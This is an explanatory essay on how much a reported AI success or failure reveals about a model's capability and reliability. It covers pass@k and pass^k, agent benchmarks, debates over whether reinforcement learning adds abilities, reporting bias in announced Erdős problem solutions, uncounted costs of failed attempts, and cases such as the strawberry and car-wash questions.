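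Repeating the demonstration helps less than one might think. For M tasks drawn at random, with N attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average score as

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{N}\right)$$

where τ² measures how much p varies from task to task and the bar denotes an average over tasks. More attempts shrink the second term but leave τ² alone. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which is far too confident. With a single task, even a thousand attempts leave the whole of τ² in place.

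### At least one success, and nothing but successes

Two measures describe what happens when a model tries the same task k times. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The opposite measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is pᵏ. The agent benchmark τ-bench introduced it in 2024.

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts has about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸). Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is the right measure for someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a correct result, such as a mathematician with a proof checker. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs pass^k, the chance that all k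 attempts succeed, because every failure reaches a customer. Since even a model that usually fails is likely to succeed once in enough attempts, a reported success is much weaker evidence of reliability when nobody knows how many attempts preceded it.

Both formulas apply to one task at a time, and using an average score in them can give a very wrong result. Suppose a model averages 50% on a benchmark. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, its chance of solving a random task eight times in a row is 50%. If it solves every task half of the time, that chance is 0.4%.

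To estimate pass@k, testers usually run more than k attempts. The standard estimate is the proportion of all possible groups of k of those attempts that contain at least one success. If one of 20 attempts succeeds, a quarter of the possible groups of five contain it, so the estimated pass@5 is 25%.

### How reliable current agents are

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to an application. Each model attempted every task 20 times. A language model played the customer or employee, and a program checked the final database for missing, wrong or unwanted changes. These are the results for four of the stronger models:

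| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved every time | Tasks solved 1–19 times | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, have almost the same average, but they behave very differently. Astra solved 46% of the tasks every time, against 13% for Kimi. Kimi solved 94% of them at least once, against 71% for Astra. (For 20 successes in a row, Li and colleagues report slightly higher figures, 46.9% and 17.6%, because their formula gives partial credit for a task solved 19 times out of 20.)

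This makes a single success by Astra stronger evidence that the model can solve the same task consistently than a single success by Kimi. A randomly chosen successful attempt by Astra has a 78% chance of coming from a task it solved all 20 times. For Kimi, the chance is 23%. Readers could not have inferred this difference from the two average scores alone.

The models run through Microsoft's Azure service may be capable of some tasks they never solved in the test, because they used medium reasoning effort and at most 4,096 tokens per response. Part of the variation between attempts also came from the simulated customer, which phrased things differently from one attempt to the next. That is arguably realistic, since real customers do the same.

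Failures were also easy to mistake for successes. Among nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models, 81% ended normally after the model had changed some record. Someone who read only the final message could well have posted one of these as a successful demonstration.

Other tests find similar gaps. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, many models' scores fall to between a third and a half when they must succeed on all three attempts instead of at least one. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work in several stages, finds that reliability depends on the kind of task as well as the model. On tasks it labels "stop", GPT-6 Astra's score for three correct attempts equalled its score for at least one, so its attempts at each task either all succeeded or all failed. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on those tasks and more reliable on the ones labelled "go", while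 Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse pattern. A model's reliability on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its reliability on another.

Success rates are only part of what users mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also counts whether an agent takes similar steps each time and whether its costs stay predictable. An agent that always succeeds but takes different steps each time may be hard to audit.

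### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards might raise a model's scores by teaching it to solve problems it could not solve before, or by making it succeed more often on problem it already solved occasionally. A higher average score fits both explanations, so researchers compare pass@k before and after training. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the trained model should score higher at k = 1, and the untrained one should catch up as k grows.

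Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from open models before and after training. In one controlled comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 olympiad-style problems held out of training. Its single-attempt score rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. With three times as much training, the single-attempt score reached 28.3% and pass@256 fell to 63.9%.

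On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes models find correct answers more efficiently without giving them fundamentally new ways to reason.

The base model may have guessed some of its correct answers. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the pattern was the same in programming, where passing a full set of software tests by guessing is very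 hard.

The claim that training narrows what a model can solve is less certain. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms on the olympiad-style problems, and pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On an easier set, all six scored slightly higher than the base model. These results are better described as no clear gain than as a loss, although the decline with longer training is harder to dismiss.

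Reinforcement learning is likely to bring little gain on the hardest problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce a correct answer in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, and GRPO gets no training signal from the other groups. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this. They found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, then resumed reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five small models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The limit can therefore be passed, though the models in this study needed a little outside help. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model could exceed its base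 model when it learned from a stronger model's solutions.

### The replies

Several groups disagree with Yue and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to the pass@k measure itself. It proposes counting an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct, and concludes that training does promote correct reasoning. The criticism is fair in mathematics but applies less to programming.

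*KARL* (2026) describes an agent that searches documents. After training, its best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen, which *KARL* presents as a sign of new abilities. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that. Suppose training raises the chance of solving some task in a single attempt from 0.02 to 0.2. The trained model then succeeds at least once in two attempts 36% of the time, and the base model at least once in sixteen only 28% of the time. Yet the base model could already do the task, and with 256 attempts it would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time. *KARL* also reports solutions to prompts that had previously gone unsolved, but a task with a low chance of success on each attempt can easily go unsolved for a while.

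Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, offer a possible reconciliation. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool and gave it 64 attempts at each test question. On mathematics without the tool, the model solved 84 of 100 problems both before and after training. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, such as one about the nationality of a film's director, the total rose from 77 to 81. They conclude that reinforcement learning can add abilities when a task requires several dependent steps.

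The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The trained model gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. A model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt also has a better than even chance of failing all 64 attempts, so the model may have been able to solve some of the five before training. According to the paper, training shifted the model towards search strategies it already had and improved its use of what it found.

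A larger test of agents points the other way. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on office tasks separate from their benchmark, and its average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. When Milletarì and Kundu analysed the results, they found that the trained model's advantage in solving a task at least once was no longer statistically significant at five attempts and almost vanished at twenty, while success on every attempt became more common. These tasks also take many dependent steps, so the distinction between agents and plain mathematics doesn't settle the question. Despite the higher average, Milletarì and Kundu count 126 tasks on which the trained model did worse, against 291 on which it did better, though many of those differences are small enough to be chance.

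On balance, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues for the kind of training they studied. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) reaches a similar view, and cites theoretical work suggesting that the effort needed to find truly new solutions can grow exponentially when the base model's pass@k is poor. But most of these experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, so they are weak evidence about the much larger runs behind the leading models.

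Part of the disagreement is also about what "new ability" means. A model that picks its tokens at random gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it could "solve" nearly anything. Experimenters have to set a limit, at 64, 256 or 1,024 attempts, and that limit determines which abilities count as new. If training raises p from one in a million to one in two, a theorist may call it greater efficiency, but in practice the model can now do something it couldn't do before.

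### How this changes the reading of a lone success

Training affects how strongly one success is evidence of reliability. Yue and colleagues plotted how often a model solved each problem and found that training produced more problems with success rates near 100%, fewer with rates of 10% or 20%, and more with rates of zero. When a model's success rates cluster at the extremes, lucky successes are uncommon. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks 95% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. If it succeeds once on a random task, there is a 99% chance that the task is in the reliable half. This reasoning applies to tasks like those in the training. Training has done less to push success rates apart on unusual tasks, so one success there deserves more caution.

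A first success is also poor evidence that an ability is new. Suppose ten people each try a task once with an old model whose p is 0.001, and ten others try it once with a new model whose p is 0.1. The chance of at least one success is about 1% in the first group and 65% in the second. Observers would probably see the old model fail every time and the new one succeed at least once, even though the old model could already do the task on rare occasions. Detecting those rare successes would take a few thousand attempts with the old model.

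Even a rare success may matter, because further training on similar tasks may raise the success rate from one in fifty to one in two. That improvement isn't guaranteed, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k describes the current model and neither predicts nor limits what it will do after more training.

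## How many attempts lie behind a reported success

The calculation for a single success assumed that the testers made one attempt and would have reported it whatever the result. Most people who try a model on a hard problem don't commit to reporting the result, and if the model makes no progress, they tell nobody.

In a post on 17 January, Tao (2026) called this one of the biggest statistical biases in judging how often AI tools succeed. A person or company that makes no progress on an open problem has little reason to announce it, and an announced failure is less likely to spread on social media. The result is reporting bias, the distortion that arises when people publish successes more often than failures, or the reverse. (With easy tasks it is often the embarrassing failure that spreads.)

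In August, Tao (2026) returned to the bias in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calling it "severe" and listing what announcements often leave out: the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing power used, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. The essay also states the claim about AI's ability as a template, in which some tools, at some expense and with some supervision, will accomplish some research tasks with some success rate. A typical announcement specifies the tool and the task but not the expense, supervision or success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Bloom also runs the Erdős website.

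### Two hundred attempts instead of one

The sceptic in the earlier example gave a 10% chance that success was common (p = 0.5) and a 90% chance that it was rare (p = 0.02). One success in one attempt had a likelihood ratio of 25 and raised the sceptic's 10% to 74%.

Now suppose somebody made 200 attempts at the problem and would have posted only a success. The reader sees the same post. If success is rare, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.98. If success is common, the chance is almost 1. The post was nearly certain to appear either way, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.02, and the sceptic should move from 10% to 10.2%.

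In general, if a reader hears about n independent attempts only when at least one succeeds, the likelihood ratio between success rates p₁ and p₂ is

$$\frac{1-(1-p_1)^n}{1-(1-p_2)^n}$$

With n = 1 this is just p₁/p₂. As n grows, the top and bottom both approach 1. For the sceptic's two hypotheses it gives:

| Attempts behind the post | Chance of a post if success is rare | Likelihood ratio | Sceptic's new probability of "common" |
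|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 25 | 74% |
| 5 | 10% | 10 | 53% |
| 10 | 18% | 5.5 | 38% |
| 50 | 64% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 200 | 98% | 1.02 | 10% |

Ten attempts, which is an ordinary evening with a chatbot, already remove most of the evidence.

A success picked from many attempts is still good evidence of capability, but almost no evidence of reliability. The post refutes "never", because no number of attempts produces a success if p is zero. It also counts heavily against rates far below 1/n. If p were one in a million, 200 attempts would produce a success only 0.02% of the time. In classical terms, the 95% lower bound for p is one in 20 after one success in a single attempt, but about one in 3,900 after "at least one success in 200".

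A reported success disproves the claim that a model can never solve a problem only if the answer was checked carefully enough. Suppose a model can't solve a problem at all, but a careless checker accepts one wrong answer in 100. That check may be good enough for one attempt but much too weak for 200, over which there is an 87% chance that at least one wrong answer gets through.

Readers rarely know n, the number of attempts, and even a modest suspicion that it was large greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that a post describes the only attempt and a 10% chance that it describes the best of 200. If success is common (50% per attempt), the probability of seeing the post is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. If success is rare (2% per attempt), it is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98, or about 0.12. The likelihood ratio is then about 4.7, compared with 25 if the reader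 were certain there was only one attempt. It falls this far because long searches, though unusual, produce most of the posts when success is rare.

### Many users, each trying once

A reported success can mislead even when nobody hides failed attempts. If 200 people each try a problem once and the one who succeeds posts about it, the success rate is 1 in 200, the same as if one person had tried 200 times and succeeded once. The person who posts can truthfully write "I asked once and it worked", but has no way of counting all the attempts that could have led to a similar post, which is the number that matters.

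Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price, one of the pair behind the proof of problem 728, got a solution to an Erdős problem from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. Prominent mathematicians had failed to solve it, and the model appears to have used a method new to problems of this kind. Price needed only one prompt, but many people were putting Erdős problems to chatbots by then, and no one knows how many had tried this one. Failed attempts by others wouldn't make the proof less impressive, but Price's success with one prompt doesn't show that the next person to ask would also get a proof.

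It also matters whether the unseen attempts were at the same problem or at different ones. Suppose a model attempts 200 different problems once each, with a 50% chance of solving each of 20 problems and a 2% chance of solving each of the other 180. It should solve about ten of the 20 and three or four of the 180, so a reported success has a 74% chance of coming from a problem that the model solves half the time, just as in the original calculation. But the reader can't infer how many such problems there are. If there were two rather than 20, the model would still be over 99% likely to solve at least one of the 200 problems, but a reported success would probably come from a problem it rarely solves.

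Reporting only a success hides how reliable the model is on that problem if it was retried, and how unusual the problem was if many others were tried. Many real searches involve both retrying problems and trying many of them.

Published papers are selected as well. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, collected 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and 20 August 2026. The papers that disclosed a substantive contribution from AI yielded 717 records of named open problems, 71% of them labelled "fully resolved". (A language model assigned the labels from the papers' own descriptions, and nobody checked the mathematics.) To get 71% from an underlying success rate of 2%, a success would have to be about 120 times as likely as a failure to appear in a paper. That is plausible, since few people write papers about failed attempts. But part of the difference surely reflects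 a higher success rate, because these researchers picked problems they thought they could solve, did much of the work themselves, and often had newer models than those used to measure the 2% rate.

### When somebody counts the failures

The 2% comes from efforts to record every attempt. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a website by Mehmet Mars Seven based on an idea of the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili, documents both successful and failed attempts at open problems. Most of its early entries came from GPT-5.2 Pro. In a January post, Tao praised the project and put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two", with the successes overwhelmingly among the easiest problems.

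That same month, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to prove problem 281, and Tao called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open mathematical problem. Unusually, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported the proof and the database together. A reader who saw only the proof would have formed a very different impression of the model.

The one-to-two-percent figure is approximate. On the website, "solved" means only that a model produced a claimed solution. Volunteers then add labels such as "accepted", "incorrect", "trivial", "known" (the answer was already in print) or "technicality" (the answer fits the wording but misses the intended problem). The rate depends on which labels count, and Tao doesn't specify in his post which ones do.

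The figure can also describe two different situations. If GPT-5.2 Pro had a 2% chance on every problem, 50 attempts at each would solve about 64% of them. If it could reliably solve 2% of the problems and had no chance on the rest, more attempts would add nothing. The evidence from that winter favours something close to the second. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao estimates the share of open problems that are simple enough for current tools to solve with minimal help at one or two percent. In Patel's podcast interview *Terence Tao*, he mentions three separate efforts to run leading models on every remaining problem. These efforts produced minor observations and found some old solutions in the literature, but no further solution by AI alone.

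#### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

The most detailed count comes from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which covers 700 "open" Erdős problems. Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, solved four of them and matched nine with older solutions. Aletheia is an agent built on Gemini Deep Think that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and checks them itself. It ran on all 700 problems from 2 to 9 December 2025, and its checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct.

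Human mathematicians then graded the 212 answers. They set aside 12 as ambiguous and found 137 of the other 200 fundamentally flawed. The remaining 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Some of the problem statements contained slips, but more often a term or symbol was ambiguous because nobody had given Aletheia the conventions that Bloom's site uses. Of the other 13 answers, five were published solutions that Aletheia had found, and four were solutions it had worked out itself that people later found in print. Only four were new, and two of those settled just one part of a problem with several parts.

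A press office could honestly have reported any of several success rates from this one experiment:

| What counts as a success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Technically correct answer (63) | 200 graded answers | 31.5% |
| Correct answer to the intended question (13) | 200 graded answers | 6.5% |
| Correct answer to the intended question (13) | 700 problems | 1.9% |
| New result, whole or partial (4) | 700 problems | 0.6% |

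The last figure, 4/700, is closest to what people mean by "solving open problems". *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13/700 is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 mix proofs with literature searches and the 700 were "open" only according to a website. The doubt about which problems were open also applies to 4/700. People graded only the answers that Aletheia's checker had passed, so there may have been correct proofs among the other 488.

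The number of new results had fallen from nine to four by 5 February 2026. (*From Solvers to Research*, published in July, gives an older count of five.) Feng and colleagues attribute each decrease to the discovery of earlier literature, not to errors in the proofs. They also judge that none of the four would make a research paper alone, and that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. If DeepMind had announced each solution as it came in, readers would have heard of nine new theorems and perhaps a few corrections.

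#### 353 formal statements

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) describes a second DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, which uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write proofs in Lean. After each turn, Lean checks the draft and returns any error messages, and the model revises the draft in response. The team ran the system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean by then, and it proved nine, or 2.5%.

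Adamczewski and Bloom later went through the nine statements, which belong to seven problems because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants. Four problems were unambiguously resolved. A fifth now counts as solved on Bloom's site, although its answer depends on what "density" means. The other two remain open, one with two of its three parts settled and the other with only a variant proved. The fair summary is nine statements out of 353, with four problems completely resolved. Dividing four by 353 would be wrong because the 353 are statements, not problems.

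An "attempt" here also involves far more than a single prompt. The full system runs ten provers that share their drafts, uses other models to rank those drafts, and stops work on an unsolved problem only after 3,000 episodes, each a long exchange between a model and Lean. A user who typed one of the nine problems into Gemini 3.1 Pro should expect a far lower success rate than the system's.

After the main run, the team tried a much simpler agent 100 times on each of the nine statements. It proved all nine at least once, at higher cost on the harder ones. But the team had chosen these nine because the full system had already succeeded on them, so the result can't show how the simple agent would have done on the other 344.

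These rates depend on the problems and the model. AlphaProof Nexus also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, or 9%. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on the same 492 with a simple set of tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. It resolved 147, or 30%. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention, so the jump from 2.5% to 9% reflects easier problems, while the jump from 9% to 30% reflects mainly a newer model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by late October 2026 OpenAI had released over 700 proofs, which settled many of the hardest problems on Bloom's list. The one or two percent of Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro could solve in January is therefore no longer a good estimate for the best models.

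### Whether a low success rate matters

One reply is that a high success rate is unnecessary if failures are cheap. A mathematician who finds a proof after 50 false starts still has a proof. Tao himself says that solving one or two percent of more than 600 open problems still yields an impressive number of solutions. AI companies, he told Patel, "can buy scale, and you just pick the winners". Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of each solved Erdős problem at a few hundred dollars, which is very little for a theorem.

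The reply is right about the value of such systems, provided that someone counts all the costs. The few hundred dollars cover the searches that succeeded. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the full cost of discovery, because they had to run the system on all 353 statements to find the tractable ones. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is c/p. If every search, including the failed ones, had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine statements and over $26,000 for each of the four complete problems. Failed searches ran to the limit, so the real figures may be higher.

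Papers often leave failures out of their cost figures. *h1* (2026), which describes another theorem-proving system, also reports cost only for successes, to allow a comparison with AlphaProof Nexus. All of the system's attempts at problem 125 ran into Lean timeouts, so the cost comparison omits that problem, although it is one of the harder ones. *OEIS Open* reports an average cost of $10 per conjecture that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved. If the 345 failures each used most of their $50 budget, the total spending comes to around $127 per resolved conjecture.

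Adamczewski and Bloom include failed attempts when they estimate the cost of a later model's solutions to much harder problems. They arrive at roughly $10,000 per solution, which they suggest may be modest for an important open problem.

The work needed to check an AI's output depends on the kind of output. When AlphaProof Nexus failed, it often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma, or relied on "established results" that turned out not to exist. A referee could spend days finding either flaw in an ordinary paper. Lean rejects both automatically, so the experts only had to confirm that the successful proofs proved the right statements. Aletheia wrote in prose, and people had to read 212 answers to find four new results, or 53 answers for each. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of the work was searching the literature and working out whether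 each proof addressed the intended problem, neither of which Lean can do. They complain that people who say AI is "accelerating science" tend to present only the cases where it saved time and leave out the hours spent checking bad output. Most work outside mathematics and software has no equivalent of Lean, so at a 2% success rate the checking can easily take more work than the successes are worth.

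Running a model on many problems also helps a company more than it helps most users. A company that wants ten new theorems, and doesn't care which, can try a thousand problems. A mathematician stuck on one lemma can only try that lemma again, which helps little if the model's chance of proving it is close to zero. Tao expects the same pattern with famous problems. After an AI solves one and the news spreads, people who try it on their own favourite problem will be back to the 1% or 2% success rate. That low rate matters a great deal to these people, who are also the most likely to be misled by the announcement.

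### What a report should disclose

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved ten open mathematics problems, each for less than $2,000 at the prices of an existing model. Willison (2026) noticed that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who confirmed that "we did try other major problems without success" but gave no number.

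If OpenAI tried 20 problems, its model solved half of them, at no more than about $4,000 per solution. If it tried 1,000, the model solved 1%, and the cost could have been as high as $200,000 per solution. No one had made progress on the main question in any of these problems for at least a decade, so either result would be remarkable. But a mathematician deciding whether to spend $2,000 on a problem of similar difficulty would want to know the success rate.

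Some norms already exist. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, asks authors to include a section on the tools and computing resources they used. That covers some of what Tao found missing, but the recommendation as Tao quotes it makes no mention of failed attempts. A few plain sentences could supply them, for example:

> We chose 40 problems before starting. We gave the model five attempts at each, with a limit of $100 per attempt, and spent $17,000 in total. It claimed to have solved nine problems. One of the solutions was correct and, as far as we can tell, new. The model found it in two of the five attempts. We gave no mathematical hints.

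A reader can work out from this invented example the success rate on the chosen problems (one in 40), the reliability on the solved one (roughly two in five), the cost of a success ($17,000) and how far to trust the model's own claims (one in nine). Choosing the problems beforehand matters because a group that chooses afterwards can drop the ones that went badly without saying so. The report should also name the model and the date, describe who or what filtered the answers before a person saw them, and define an attempt, since "five attempts" could mean five prompts or five searches of 3,000 episodes.

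Even a scrupulous group can disclose only its own attempts. Counting everyone else's requires a shared log like Ivanisvili and Seven's, and it works only if people record their failures. Without such a log, a reader can still roughly estimate the number of attempts, n, from how easy the task is to try, how many people would want to try it, and whether anyone would have published a failure. For a famous puzzle that anyone can paste into a chatbot, n may well be in the thousands. An unpublished lemma from someone's own research may have been tried only by that person, perhaps just a few times or even once.

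## What one failure shows

Failures also spread, especially on tasks that look easy, and the arithmetic for a single success works for them too.

Let p again be the probability that a model succeeds on one attempt at a task. One failure proves that p is less than 1, so the model doesn't always get the task right, but it rules out little else. A model that succeeds 95% of the time fails one attempt in 20, so a single failure doesn't exclude that success rate at the usual level of confidence.

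A run of failures is more informative. A model fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Ten failures without a success put p below 26% (the shortcut gives 30%), 20 failures put it below 14%, and 100 put it below 3%. Likewise, 100 successes without a failure put the failure rate below 3%.

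The more surprising a failure is, the more it should change a reader's belief. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that a model succeeds at an easy task 95% of the time, and a 10% chance that it succeeds only half the time. A failure is ten times as likely in the second case, so the reader's 10% rises to 53%. Now suppose the task is hard and the model's success rate is either 50% or 2%. A failure is only about twice as likely at the lower rate, so a sceptic who was already 90% sure of that rate moves to about 95%. As with a success, these calculations assume that somebody would have reported the attempt whether the model succeeded or failed.

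### The possible causes of a failure

To succeed at a task, a model must have the ability to do it, interpret the prompt as intended, have a large enough budget and the right tools, and not refuse to answer, and the grader must recognise a correct answer. A failure shows only that at least one of these conditions was missing, while a success, barring luck and grading errors, shows that all of them were met. A model that always had the ability would still fail 23% of its attempts if each of the other five conditions were independently missing 5% of the time.

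A reported failure sometimes comes from the test rather than the model. Early versions of *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on how models apply rules with exceptions, reported that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of 11 cases right at low reasoning effort. In a rerun on the same cases, it got all 11 right. The paper now withdraws the result and names the test harness as the most likely cause of the low score.

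The prompt can matter just as much. Quanta Magazine reports that Barreto and Price, who used GPT-5.2 on Erdős problems, found that it did worse if they told it a problem was unsolved. A tester who described each problem as open might have recorded a long run of failures and calculated a low upper bound for p. That bound would have been correct for that prompt, but it could have understated what the model could do with a different prompt. Barreto and Price were describing their experience and did not publish a controlled comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

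A tester can distinguish a failure of elicitation from a missing ability by changing one condition and trying again. If the model then succeeds reliably, it already had the ability. If it keeps failing after many serious changes, it probably lacks the ability, though somebody may still find a better prompt.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

In 2024, people noticed that leading chatbots could not count the r's in "strawberry". They usually answered two, with complete confidence.

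Much of the explanation lies in how a model receives text. GPT-4o, for example, gets "strawberry" as three tokens, "st", "raw" and "berry", each represented by a number. The letters themselves are not part of the input. To count the r's, the model has to have learned how each token is spelled, find none in the first, one in the second and two in the third, and add them up. (*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) prints the first token as "str", which gives the word a fourth r. People make this kind of mistake too.)

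Repeated letters may also make counting harder, so *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) measures them separately from the number of tokens. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) isolates the effect of tokens by presenting the same string of letters with and without separators, which keep the letters from merging into larger tokens. It calls tokenization "a crucial yet often under-explored factor" in counting.

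The failure was real and general. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* tested GPT-4o on the number of r's in 7,790 words and found a significant failure rate. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) turned the question into four tasks on 500 random words, including counting all the letters in a word and counting the distinct ones. The screenshots were therefore fair evidence of a weakness in handling spelling but poor evidence about reasoning in general, since few other tasks depend on letters the model doesn't receive.

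*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes miscounting the r's in "strawberry" as an error that models no longer make. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) agrees that the most advanced models answer the original question correctly, but it shows ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini making mistakes on slight variations in November 2025, such as "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r. It also presents evidence that developers had trained models on the famous question. The examples came from a few deliberate attempts to trip up models that have since been superseded, so they don't give a failure rate for today's models. But they make a correct answer to the original question nearly worthless as evidence that a model can count letters.

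### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. His post reached Hacker News, a technology forum, and drew 943 comments.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question once, and 11 answered correctly. On ten further attempts each, five models were right every time, 33 were wrong every time, and 15 were right some of the time. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first attempt and then wrong on all ten others. GLM-4.7 was wrong on the first attempt and then right on six of the ten. A screenshot of the first attempt would have given the wrong impression of either model.

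By the bound above, a model that failed all ten attempts might still succeed up to 26% of the time, and one that passed all ten might fail as often. Wunderlich works for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models and tools for improving their answers, so it has an interest in showing that models need help. But Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and only 71.5% chose "drive", which makes it harder to treat a wrong answer as proof that a model can't reason.

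Jo (2026) looked for the cause in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* by testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash 100 metres away. With no further instructions, the model failed all 20 attempts. Background facts, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the score to 6 out of 20. Instructions to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, raised it to 17. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures. A prompt that combined everything scored 20 out of 20.

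The 20 failures put the success rate for the bare question below 14%, but the same model was right every time with a different prompt, so it clearly had the relevant knowledge. When Jo followed up wrong answers to the bare question by asking how the car would get washed, the model corrected itself 95% of the time, although that question gives a strong hint. Jo's experiment also nearly produced a false result, because the first version of the scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive", could not classify answers that discussed both, and gave every prompt a score of 0%.

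In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly seven open-weight models favoured "walk" over "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Six favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away, and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. At any distance, the models favoured walking less for the car wash than for a coffee shop, by a roughly constant amount. The purpose of the trip therefore affected their answers, but at short range the distance outweighed it. This fits Jo's result, since a prompt that makes the model state the purpose first could give the purpose enough weight to change the answer.

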